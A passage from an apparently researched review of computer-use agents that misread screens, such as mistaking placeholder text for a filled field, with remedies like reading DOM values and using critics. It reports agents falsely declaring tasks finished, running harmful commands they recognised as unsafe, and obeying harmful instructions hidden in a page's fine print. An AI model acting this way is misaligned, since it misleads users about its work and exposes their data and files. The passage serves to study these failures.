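A misread field could still contribute to these failures. An agent that leaves the City field empty but does everything else correctly may pass 26 of 27 checkpoints. Its partial score would be about 96% if the checkpoints counted equally, but the task would be incomplete. The agents in the June tests would probably not have noticed the empty field, since they spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors.

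### A paired test for suggestion text

None of these studies counted how many placeholders the agents saw, so nobody can calculate how often agents misread one. The paired test, which shows "London" once as a placeholder and once as a real value, could measure this as well as help separate the causes of the error. The researcher would score mistaking a placeholder for a value separately from mistaking a value for a placeholder.

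The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent sees 200 pairs:

| True state of the City field | Agent says "empty" | Agent says "filled in" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, with "London" as a placeholder | 160 | 40 |
| Filled in with "London" | 10 | 190 |

The agent mistakes 40 of 200 placeholders for values (20%) and 10 of 200 values for placeholders (5%). Its overall accuracy is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. With 200 pairs, the 20% error rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

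Overall accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because it depends on the mix of fields. Suppose that, of 1,000 fields on real forms, 900 contain values and 100 show placeholders (also invented numbers):

| | This agent | An agent that always says "filled in" |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders taken for values | 20 | 100 |
| Values taken for placeholders | 45 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 90.0% |

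The second agent never recognises an empty field, yet its accuracy is only 3.5 percentage points lower than the first agent's. The first agent misreads placeholders at four times the rate it misreads real values, but it makes more mistakes on values because there are nine times as many of them. Of the 125 fields it calls empty, 45 contain a value, which it might overwrite.

A few precautions would make the results more useful:

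- The agent should see the two versions in separate sessions, so that it can't compare them.
- The researcher should report pairs that people can't tell apart either separately, as cases of perceptual aliasing.
- The fields should come from a broad sample of real websites, since an agent might do well with one site's shade of grey and badly with another's.
- Some trials should ask the agent to fill in any empty fields, and record whether it types in this one. A direct question about the field may make the agent look more carefully than it would during ordinary work.

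## How one misreading becomes a wasted or harmful action

An agent that mistakes the grey "London" for an entry does harm only if it then relies on that mistake to do something it cannot undo.

### How a false belief spreads

A misreading begins with one screenshot, but it enters the agent's history of the run as soon as the agent writes it down. On the delivery form, it might spread like this:

| Step | What the agent writes | City field |
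|---|---|---|
| 4 | The city is already there, so the postcode is next | Empty |
| 5 | The address is complete | Empty |
| 8 | The site rejected the address, so the postcode must be wrong | Empty |
| 9 | Retyping the postcode | Empty |

At step 4, the agent could have corrected the mistake by looking more closely at the field. By step 8, it is relying on its own earlier statement that the address is complete, so it looks for the fault elsewhere. If the harness passes on only a written summary of earlier steps, the agent cannot return to the screenshot it misread. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the same process in agents generally, where an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis for the steps after it.

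*EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, describes a run in which an agent had everything it needed to finish the task after its fifth action, but misread the page and kept going. It then overlooked the key information on the last screen and gave a wrong answer.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to recover from a mistake as more steps pass after it. The researchers collected failed runs of desktop tasks, and experts identified the action where each run first went wrong. The researchers then replayed the run to a point some steps after the mistake and let an agent take over, with the history of the earlier steps. They also recorded whether the agent recognised the mistake as soon as it took over.

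| Agent | Success one step after the mistake | Three steps after | Five steps after | Recognised the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Bu and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the software is further from the state it should be in and because the history misleads the agent. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but a researcher could do so by giving the agent the same screen without the history.

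Recognising a mistake was not enough to recover from it. GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the mistakes with or without Jedi-7B, a model that finds the place to click, but it recovered more than twice as often with it. Mistakes about planning or progress were harder to recover from than badly executed actions. This is discouraging for the delivery form, where the false belief that an address is complete is a mistake about progress. However, the 1,216 test cases cover 11 types of error, and the agents tested are well behind the best current ones.

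### Loops, wrong submissions and false completions

If the site keeps rejecting the address, the agent may retype the postcode until it runs out of steps. *MatToolBench* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to compare two spectra in a program for materials scientists. It kept clicking the wrong toolbar icons and had opened 19 data grids by step 40, without ever selecting both spectra. This began as a grounding error, but a misreading could lead to the same kind of loop. About 30% of the runs the researchers inspected contained at least one grounding error, and the agent recovered in half of those runs.

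A loop can also begin after the agent has succeeded. Kodandaram and colleagues describe an agent that added a sheet to an Excel workbook, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept adding sheets. In another run, the agent made the opposite mistake while saving a Word document as a PDF. It chose the right format but never clicked the final Save button. Across all five models, agents stopped too early, repeated themselves or continued to no effect in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%).

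If the delivery site accepts an address without a city, the agent will submit a wrong order and probably report success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents ended a run this way when something went wrong on a website. They built 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites. In one version of each task the site worked normally, and in the other they added a problem that a competent user could get around, such as a temporary error or a misplaced label. They judged success by what the website had stored, not by what the agent reported.

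| How the failed run ended | Six agents that received page text | Three agents that received only screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the run finished with a required change missing | 75% | 42% |
| The agent did not finish, usually because it repeated an action | 7% | 57% |
| The agent made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone | 18% | Under 1% |

On the altered sites, the screenshot-only agents declared 38% to 51% of their runs finished, but 65% to 94% of those runs had failed. These agents were already weak, completing only about 10% to 34% of the tasks on the normal sites. Not every failed run that was declared finished is a false claim of success, because a run counts as declared finished even if the agent's last message admits a problem.

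Many of the false completions were not misreadings. In one common type of alteration, the site confirmed a change that it hadn't saved. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an imitation of Amazon, read the false confirmation correctly, and finished at step five without checking the order's status. The six text-based agents failed 70% of their runs with this type of alteration. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents that use screens also often rely on visible feedback and stop without checking that the file or setting they were supposed to change has changed.

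### Which actions the agent can undo

The missing city does no harm until the agent presses "Place order", because anyone can still type it in. After that, the user depends on the delivery company to correct the address before the parcel leaves.

| Action | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|
| Typing in a draft or ticking a box on an unsubmitted form | Yes |
| Booking a ticket | Often, but perhaps for a fee |
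| Sending a message | No, although it can send a correction |
| Making a payment | No, unless the other side agrees to return the money |
| Deleting a file | Only if a copy survives |

Researchers differ on which actions count as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the agent's software cannot by itself restore the earlier state, as with a sent email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle category for actions that the agent can make up for, such as sending a mistaken notification, which it can follow with a cancellation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise allows for a correction after an email. A correction helps if the message gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it revealed a secret. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that people may remember a public message after the sender deletes it.

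Papers disagree less about which financial actions can be undone. *Task-State Governance* and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) both treat completed payments as irreversible, and the latter treats drafts as fully reversible.

*Revisable by Design* separates what an agent believes from what it has changed. Software can always remove a false belief by cutting the agent's history back to an earlier point, but this does not reverse a payment. An agent that discovers its mistake too late can do little more than tell the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents acted on an incomplete list that left out a second match for the user's request. When Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match afterwards, in its final message, 63% of the time.

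### How small error rates add up

A simple model shows how rare misreadings accumulate over a long task. Let *p* be the probability that the agent misreads the screen at a given step, *d* the probability that it detects and corrects the misreading in time, and *n* the number of steps. The probability of an undetected misreading at one step is p(1 − d). If the steps are independent, then:

chance of no undetected misreading = (1 − p(1 − d))^n

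The table uses a misreading rate of 1% per step, which is only an illustration.

| Detection probability *d* | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 13% |
| 5.9%, GUI-Owl-7B's recognition rate | 62% | 15% |
| 65.4%, Qwen3-VL-Plus's recognition rate | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 67% |
| 98% | 99% | 96% |

The two recognition rates from Bu and colleagues are rough stand-ins for *d*. They cover all kinds of mistakes, and an agent may recognise a mistake without correcting it. But Bu and colleagues checked only whether the agent recognised the mistake immediately, and it might have recognised it later.

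In this model, detecting half of the misreadings helps as much as making half as many. But an agent that detects 80% of them still has a one in three chance of missing at least one misreading over 200 steps, although not every missed error spoils the task.

### Why misreadings are not independent

The formula treats each step as independent, with the same chance of error. In practice, a website usually shows all its field hints in one style, so an agent that misreads the City field will probably misread the County field too. The average rate therefore hides a large difference between sites.

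Suppose an agent never misreads anything on 90% of sites, but misreads 10% of screens on the rest. Its average rate is still 1%. If it spends 50 steps on one site and can't detect its own misreadings, its chance of a clean run is about 90%, compared with 61% if every screen had the same 1% risk. On one of the difficult sites, however, it makes five mistakes on average and almost never completes a run without one.

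Retrying doesn't help much either. In this example, about 10% of runs contain a misreading. If misreadings happened at random, two runs of the same task would both contain one only 1% of the time. Because the site causes them, both runs contain one about 10% of the time.

Results from Bu and colleagues suggest that agents' failures cluster by task. OpenCUA-32B, an open model, completed 34.1% of desktop tasks on average. If every task were equally difficult, it would succeed in all four attempts on only 1.4% of tasks. It actually did so on 15.5%. Some tasks are therefore reliably easy for it and others reliably hard, though the difference may not come from misreading.

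Detection has the same weakness. If an agent has a 50% chance of catching a misreading each time it looks, two independent looks would catch it 75% of the time. But if the agent sees the same grey word in the same way both times, the second look adds nothing. A false belief in the agent's history may also make later mistakes more likely and harder to catch, so that *p* rises and *d* falls as the run goes on.

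### Faults in the software around the model

An agent can also form a false belief because its software gives it bad information. Shao and colleagues sorted the 335 failures they had confirmed in 40 open-source programs by the stage at which they arose:

| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 |
| Choosing the next step | 104 |
| Carrying out the action | 82 |
| Reporting the result | 61 |

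The 88 failures at the observation stage are 26.3% of the total, but this figure doesn't measure the share caused by misreading, because Shao and colleagues studied faults in the tools between the model and the screen. Clevrr-Computer, for example, always gave the model a display size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. SeeAct could not see a table column reachable only by scrolling sideways, so it concluded that the column didn't exist and stopped. A model that read every screenshot perfectly would have failed in the same way.

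The averages Shao and colleagues give for each type of fault imply that about 39 of the 88 failures were problems with finding the right target, which makes them closer to grounding errors. In about 35, the program accepted something without evidence, such as a success that had not happened or an element that did not exist. In the remaining 14 or so, the tools did not pass on part of the interface state.

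The totals also don't show how often users run into these faults. The researchers first confirmed 99 faults from problem reports and their own tests. They then looked for the same faults in the other programs and counted each one they could reproduce. A fault common to many programs therefore raises the total a lot, even if it rarely causes trouble.

In 26 of the study's 40 programs, nothing reliably checked whether repeated actions were making progress, so a false belief could keep the agent in a loop. In 119 of the failures, the program behaved wrongly without any signal that would stop it. Such software would probably also miss a misreading by the model itself.

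### What users report

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, collected the experiences of people who use these agents. They analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users. Several of the accounts show what a wrong action can cost:

- An agent ordered two of an item without telling the user.
- An agent accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage.
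- An agent that was booking flights chose the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th.
- An agent looking for an item in a settings menu kept entering and leaving the menu.

Zhang and colleagues describe a possible case close to the suggestion-text error. An interviewee said an agent might enter the word "example" as an address if the user had not supplied one. The agent could copy the word from a hint in the field or make it up. They do not say which, and they attribute the error to vague instructions, not misreading.

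The other accounts have the same limitation. A user can see that the order contains two items, but not why the agent bought both. The agent may have treated its first click as failed, or it may have misinterpreted the request. The study is evidence that such errors happen outside laboratories, but not of how often they happen. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "mistake" and "fault", and some of those posts describe fears rather than events, such as the fear that an agent would wipe a hard drive.

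Even harmless failures can waste time and money. One user reported that an agent took more than two hours on a task that would have taken the user three minutes, and another user paid almost $3 for a picture of a cat.

### Agents that carry on when they should stop

The screen sometimes gives an agent a reason to stop and reconsider, such as a warning on the delivery site that the address looks incomplete. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found in *Just Do It!?* that agents often carry on when they should stop. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks, 30 of each kind in the table. A language model judged whether each agent intended to do something undesirable and whether it did so in full. The figures are averages over nine models.

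| Kind of task | Intended to go ahead | Did so in full |
|---|---|---|
| The request looks harmless, but the context makes it harmful | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Important details are missing or ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder. The folder held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another task, agents tried to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a disk that held 54. The rate of completed actions is lowest for contradictory and impossible goals, partly because nearly half of those tasks cannot be done.

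Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate of intended harmful actions, at 63.3%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5 and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1, the highest. Smaller models completed fewer harmful actions, which made them look safer, but their rates of intended harmful actions were about the same as those of most larger models.

BLIND-ACT doesn't measure misreading. The agents received the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, except for DeepSeek-R1, which received no images. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, even though it cannot have misread a screenshot. Shayegani and colleagues also refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the 80.8% is not a rate for ordinary work.

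The results suggest that a warning may not help an agent that already holds a false belief from misreading the interface. In some runs, the agent understood the problem and went ahead anyway. The model o4-mini wrote that a command would let anyone on the computer read and change the user's files, named a safer alternative, and then ran the original command. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that the 20,000-gigabyte request was unsafe but continued because the user had asked for it.

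### Interfaces that mislead on purpose

Some designers deliberately make an interface easy to misunderstand, though most of the websites and programs discussed so far in this section were not designed to deceive. For example, a shop might add an item to the basket or tick a box that lets it share the customer's data.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, each built into its own imitation website. Four agents were general models with added browser control, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use agent, were built to operate interfaces.

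All six agents resisted false urgency, shaming and claims about what other customers had bought. The pre-ticked box was more effective. None of the four general models unticked it, while the other two agents stopped to ask the user. Twenty-two people tried the same websites. Those working alone avoided the pre-ticked box only a third of the time, while people watching a recording of Operator avoided it 80% of the time. Across the 16 designs, people did better watching Operator than working alone on ten, equally well on four and worse on two.

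Another way to mislead is to put something important where few people will read it. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 39 everyday tasks, such as booking flights and renting cars. They altered the page for each task in six ways, making 234 pages. In one version, a privacy policy contained instructions that would expose the user's personal data. In another, the form had a paid membership already switched on.

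| Agent | Followed the harmful fine print | Left the paid membership on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 17.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 87.2% |

When the membership was off and the page used emotional language to sell it, the agents switched it on at most 2.6% of the time. They tended to leave settings unchanged, which protected the user here but cost money in the other case. Operator was the most cautious about fine print, but it completed at most about half of the tasks under any of the six conditions.

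Chen and colleagues report in a table that 76.9% of the 39 participants left the paid membership on, but give 35.9% in the text, so it is unclear whether people did better than the agents. People did about as badly as Operator if the table is right, and were much more careful than any agent if the text is right. All but one of the participants accepted the privacy policy that contained the harmful instructions.

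Chen and colleagues describe all six agents as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so they must have received the pages in another form. Their results are similar to those of the other general models, which suggests that misreading the screen was not the main problem.

### Missing a cue or ignoring it

An agent that leaves a pre-ticked box alone may have misread it as empty, or it may have seen the tick and not acted on it. The form ends up the same either way, but only the first error is a state misreading, which a sharper image could help prevent.

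Chen and colleagues recorded what the agents did, so their figures for the paid membership do not separate the two. The fine print is a different problem, because an agent has to read the small text to follow it. Its mistake is to treat words on a page as an instruction to obey.

Tang and colleagues looked at the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and found that noticing a manipulation and avoiding it often did not go together:

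| Did the agent's reasoning mention the manipulation? | Did the agent avoid it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it thought the task required it |
| Yes | No | Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed an extra item in the basket and went on to the checkout |
| No | Yes | GPT-4o ignored emotional language because it simply chose the first item at a reasonable price |

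Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 both noted that the pre-ticked box was ticked but ignored it, and one wrote that it therefore didn't "need to interact with that one". Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents putting the task ahead of protecting the user, especially when protection takes an extra step. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned at most six of the 16 manipulations, and usually three or four.

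An agent's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it saw. An agent that doesn't mention a tick may still have seen it, and Operator explained its decisions only when asked afterwards. A more direct test would be to stop the agent just before it submits the form and ask a copy of it whether the box is ticked. If the copy answers correctly but the original still submits the form with the box ticked, the problem is probably not its vision. The same test would work for the City field.

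## What prevents or catches the error

An agent that reads the City field's stored value does not have to judge the shade of the word "London". Some screens don't provide a stored value, so developers also change the interface, train models to look more carefully and check an agent's actions as it works.

### Reading the value

On the empty delivery form, a harness could read the City field's value and its placeholder separately:

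```js
document.querySelector("#city").value        // ""
document.querySelector("#city").placeholder  // "London"
```

If the user types "London", the first line returns "London" and the second stays the same, whatever the colour, font or image size. This adds a line of code to the harness and a few words for the model to read. The harness should read the property rather than the page's HTML, which may not change when someone types.

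The property a harness should read depends on the control. A checkbox's state is in `checked`, while its `value` is "on" by default whether or not the box is ticked. A harness that reported only `value` could make an unticked "Gift wrap" box look ticked.

No standard property marks inline suggestions, but some programs keep them apart from the user's text. The source code of Cobalt, a Google project for running web apps on televisions and similar devices, includes a text prompt that puts the suggestion in a separate, uneditable element hidden from the accessibility tree. If a user has typed "Lon" and the prompt suggests "don", an agent that reads the tree would get only "Lon", while an agent that collects all the text on the page might get both and join them.

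According to Google's web.dev guide *Build agent-friendly websites*, modern agents compare the screenshot with a list of elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree. Each source fills gaps in the other. For example, the DOM may contain a generic element that only its styling and code turn into a button, and the screenshot shows that it looks like one.

No published test seems to have measured how much less often agents misread hints when they read a field's value. An agent may also ignore the value it receives. In Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues' study of blind users, agents had a text description of the interface but still followed learned procedures that did not fit it.

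### Ghost text in a terminal

A terminal holds a grid of characters, with no separate property for the user's input. The shell, the program that reads commands, draws typed text and suggestions on the same line.

GitHub's *Introduce PromptInputModel that gives a more reliable and testable view* (2024) describes a component that the developers of VS Code added in April 2024 to track the command a user is typing. The component depends on "shell integration", a script that makes the shell report what it is doing. The developers also made the PowerShell and Bash shells report when a command continues on the next line. They displayed the component's version of the command in the status bar, with a vertical bar for the cursor, so that they could compare it with the actual command.

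The request to detect ghost text built on this component. VS Code's developers labelled it as verified and released in the editor's preview edition, but the request does not describe a method. One possible method uses the style the terminal stores for each character. If the text before the cursor is normal and the text after it is dim, the dim part is probably a suggestion. Shrinking a screenshot does not affect these styles. The method would fail if the shell showed suggestions in the normal colour or dimmed part of what the user had typed.

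The component also depends on shell integration. VS Code's *Terminal Shell Integration* describes three levels of quality, "none", "basic" and "rich", and command detection works as intended only at the "rich" level. Even that level would not resolve the case of the grey "commit this and push", because Claude Code draws its own input line inside the terminal and the shell has no information about what is on it. An agent would need the style of each character or a report from Claude Code itself.

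### Wrong labels and screens without structure

Page structure helps only if it is accurate. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can stop an agent from completing a task, and recommends an automated audit to find them. A missing label on the City field causes a further problem because the browser may use the placeholder as the field's name.

A wrong label is harder to find than a missing one. Developers can use ARIA attributes to add labels, roles and states to the accessibility tree. These attributes change a button's description but not what it does, so the description can be wrong. OpenAI has advised site owners to add ARIA to help its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, interpret their pages. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* presents this advice favourably because the tree gives each control's role and name, which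 a vision model has to guess. Roselli (2025), an accessibility specialist, criticised the advice in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO: Making the Web Worse*.

Merj, a web consultancy, deliberately gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document (Zecchini, 2026, *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*). One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs, so the true rate at which it makes this error on this page is very likely above 85%. An agent that worked only from screenshots would not have received the false labels.

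Merj built the page to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how often real labels mislead agents. Zecchini also warns that the findings apply to particular versions, and that an agent may now pass a scenario it failed in December. Merj has developed its own system for monitoring agents, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that websites need one. But its point about feedback is sound. Customers complain about a broken form, but if an agent retries it eleven times, the retries may look like one persistent customer in the site's statistics.

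On a canvas or a remote desktop, the agent may have only the picture. A similar gap arose in *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 240 tasks in 20 phone apps, when its developers recorded people using the apps. Their recording tool normally located buttons and fields from an XML description of each screen. Where the description was incomplete, they used OmniParser, a program that finds interface elements in images. OmniParser can recover a field's position, but it too works only from pixels and has no access to the field's value.

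An agent could still check whether a field is filled in by trying to select its text, because browsers don't let users select a placeholder. If the agent clicks on the City field and presses Ctrl+A, "London" will be highlighted if it is a real value but not if it is a placeholder. This takes two actions and another screenshot for each field, and the shortcut does something else in some programs. Nobody seems to have tested it as a remedy for agents.

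### Changing the interface

A site's owner can remove the ambiguity. If the delivery company moves the example to a line above the field, any text inside the field is a value. If it also marks the field as required, the browser will not submit the form while the city is missing, even if the agent has misread the field as filled. The browser's check does not help with optional fields, such as a flat number, or with fields that contain the wrong text.

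*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, September 2026) tested broader changes to web interfaces. The result, Affora, is a set of web components and design rules meant to suit both people and agents. Most of the tests used GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra with little reasoning.

Gao built 60 kinds of component, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, each in plain HTML and with eight popular libraries. One model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries. Failures were common where choices appeared only after a click, where the page did not clearly record a control's state, and where the page gave little evidence of an action's result. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the roles and names of controls raised success from 43% to 67%. Making choices and states explicit as well raised it to 90%.

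Changing the visual style made little difference as long as the underlying structure stayed the same. Gao tried 16 themes, and agents that read the DOM completed 99.5% of the tasks. Stronger visual cues did not consistently help, but success was already between 98.7% and 99.8%, so there was almost no room for improvement. The agents in that test also received screenshots with the clickable places marked, so the result is weak evidence about whether a paler hint would help an agent that has only the raw image.

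Gao then compared Affora with other ways of helping agents:

| Change | Main tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 60 (77%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| Added ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 (75%) | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| A separate file of instructions for agents | 60 of 60 (100%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Affora | 60 of 60 (100%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

The added ARIA gave no consistent gain. Adding descriptions to a page seems to help less than providing the information the agent lacks. Agents also completed all 55 attempts with tools modelled on WebMCP, a proposal for websites to offer functions that agents can call directly, but these tools covered a different set of actions. Critics of WebMCP, including Apple's browser engineers and Gustafson in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, argue that developers should improve the structure that people, screen readers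 and agents already share.

Affora's perfect scores come from interfaces that Gao built. On other people's software, the benefit depended on whether the rules covered the fault:

| Software | What Gao changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magento, an online shop | Added a fault | 15% | 7% |
| Magento | Repaired that fault | 7% | 16% |
| WebShop, a simulated shop | Applied Affora's published rules | 8% | 8% |
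| WebShop | Added a rule for its hidden option buttons | 8% | 68% |

Explaining disabled controls did not help consistently, but an error message that gave the solution after a failed attempt helped. On the delivery form, a site may therefore do better to let the agent press "Place order" and then show "Enter a city" than to grey out the button and put a note beside it saying that the form needs a city. Gao's tests did not examine placeholders, and the rule closest to the problem, that meaning should never depend on colour or position alone, is based on observation rather than a controlled test.

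Site owners have to rewrite their components, which may bring no benefit where the components are already sound. Gao did not test frontier models or human users. An agent's developer does not control the websites the agent visits and must rely on other remedies there.

### Training the agent to look first

Jin and colleagues trained agents to describe the screen before deciding what to do, a method based on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop from military theory. On the delivery form, an agent would note what each field shows, compare this with the user's request, and choose an action. It would then check that the action matched its reasoning and write a summary for the next step.

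The researchers took examples from three public datasets and had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-MAX, write the reasoning for each. After removing poor examples, they had about 9,000. They fine-tuned the agents on these and then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different answers and a program scores them. The score for the action worked like this:

| The agent's action | Score |
|---|---|
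| The correct click | 2 |
| The correct text typed | 1.5 |
| The right kind of action, but the wrong place or text | 1 |
| The wrong kind of action | 0 |

The agent could earn up to two more points for putting its answer in the required format. The score does not depend on whether the observation is true. An agent that wrongly wrote "the City field contains London" would still get full marks for format, and would lose points only if the misreading led to an action that differed from the recorded one.

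Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the judges, found far fewer hallucinations after training:

| Stage of training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 41.3% |
| After fine-tuning without the observe-first format | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| After fine-tuning with the format | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 25.0% | 21.7% |

For Qwen, more than half of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and about ten points of the 32.6-point drop came from the observe-first format. For UI-TARS, the three stages contributed similar amounts.

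The other two judges gave almost the same results for Qwen but different results for GUI-Owl-7B. Its rate fell from 54.5% to 21.3% when Gemini was the judge, and from 39.0% to 23.0% when Seed-1.8 was.

Many of the remaining hallucinations may be false alarms by Gemini. Correcting for these as before puts Qwen's true hallucination rate after training at about 7%. This estimate is sensitive to Gemini's false-alarm rate, and would be about 13% if that rate were 15% instead of 19.5%.

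Reducing hallucinations did not always improve the agents' actions. With only a general instruction, Qwen's share of correct steps on one phone dataset rose from 47.2% to 66.7% after training. UI-TARS made about half as many hallucinations after training, but its share of correct steps on the harder version of another dataset barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.3%. Jin and colleagues tested on separate parts of both datasets, but other parts supplied training examples, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar software. The training takes little compute by industry standards, but the agent has to write more before each action.

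### Showing the agent earlier examples

A developer can also show the model examples from past runs without changing the model itself. Choi and colleagues found that the choice of picture matters. When they gave GPT-5.4-mini whole screenshots from similar tasks, it misread the screen slightly less often but missed its target more often. Only a small part of each screenshot was useful, and the rest distracted the model.

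Their alternative, AGMem, stores only the part of the screen where an action had an effect, which it finds by comparing the screenshots before and after. It saves this crop with the action and a short description of the subtask. During a new task, it first looks for past runs with similar subtasks, then picks the five most relevant steps from them. If the agent seems to have gone wrong, AGMem instead retrieves examples of people recovering from similar mistakes.

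| Memory | OSWorld tasks completed | Tasks with a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% |
| Whole screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% |
| Crops, without the narrower search | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% |

Cropping alone hardly reduced misreadings, but it produced most of the improvement in completed tasks. The full system then cut misreadings by more than half but raised completions by only 1.4 percentage points, or about four tasks. Either most of the misreadings it prevented did not cause the tasks to fail, or the language model that labelled the misreadings was unreliable. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower search for the drop in misreadings, but AGMem also includes the recovery examples, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

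In one recovery example, an agent had to play an online video in VLC, a media player. It missed the Play button and wrongly believed that it had finished the task. AGMem detected the mistake and supplied similar cases. The agent then reopened the right window with a keyboard shortcut and completed the task.

AGMem needs a library of recorded runs and extra calls to a model. Its pictures may contain private information, which Choi and colleagues say developers should filter out. AGMem made no difference on WebForge, where the agent completed 2.0% of tasks with or without memory. A crop of a placeholder turning into dark text might teach an agent to recognise hints, but the experiments did not test this.

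### Checks before and after typing

*MobiFlow* briefly reports the suggestion-text error but gives no count. Phone apps often show suggested searches in a light colour, and the researchers saw models frequently mistake this for text that the user had entered and try to clear it. This is usually less serious than the error on the delivery form, because the agent wastes a step clearing an empty field but still plans to type the search.

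The instructions that the researchers gave to general-purpose models include several checks around typing:

- Before typing, the model must state whether the on-screen keyboard is visible and whether the field is active, as shown by a cursor or highlight.
- If either check fails, it must click on the field first.
- If the field has default text, it may clear the text or type over it.
- After typing, it must check the field for wrong, missing or extra characters.

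The keyboard check is useful because a keyboard fills much of a phone's screen and is easier to see than a thin cursor. It does not work on desktop computers, which usually have no on-screen keyboard. The rule on default text does not require the model to decide whether the text is a value or a hint, and it might lead the model to clear text needlessly. The researchers did not test the rules separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

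These checks also apply only when the agent decides to type. The agent that skips the City field never reaches them.

A check after typing is more reliable if the harness reads the field's value from the DOM and compares it with what the agent meant to enter. If the agent meant "London", the comparison would catch "LondonLeeds" or "Londonderry". It would not catch the error if the agent meant to enter the wrong city, such as "Leeds" from an old profile.

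To catch a skipped field, the harness has to check the whole form before submitting it. One line of JavaScript lists the name and value of every control on the page's first form:

```js
[...document.forms[0].elements].map(f => [f.name, f.value])
```

The list would include `["city", ""]`, which the harness could compare with the user's address in code, without using the model. For checkboxes, the code needs to read `checked` instead of `value`, and a form spread over several pages needs a check on each page.

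### A critic for each action

When there is no value to read, a developer can have a second model review each action before the harness carries it out. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, called a critic. At each step, the critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved. The agent reads this record and proposes an action. The critic then receives the screenshot with a red cross at the proposed click location, identifies what lies under the cross, predicts what the click will do and judges whether this serves the task. If it rejects the action, it explains why, and the agent gets another try.

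Lee and colleagues trained the critic on 52,000 examples. They created mistakes for it to find by having a model alter correct actions in 12 ways, such as clicking beside a button, typing before selecting a field or targeting something that does not exist. In 30% of the examples they hid the agent's stated intention, so that the critic would have to look at the screen rather than just approve a sensible plan.

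They tested it with two agents on web, phone and Windows tasks. The table gives the average success rates with this critic, three earlier critics and two methods that score alternative actions:

| Checker | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 31.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' critic | 50.4% | 38.3% |
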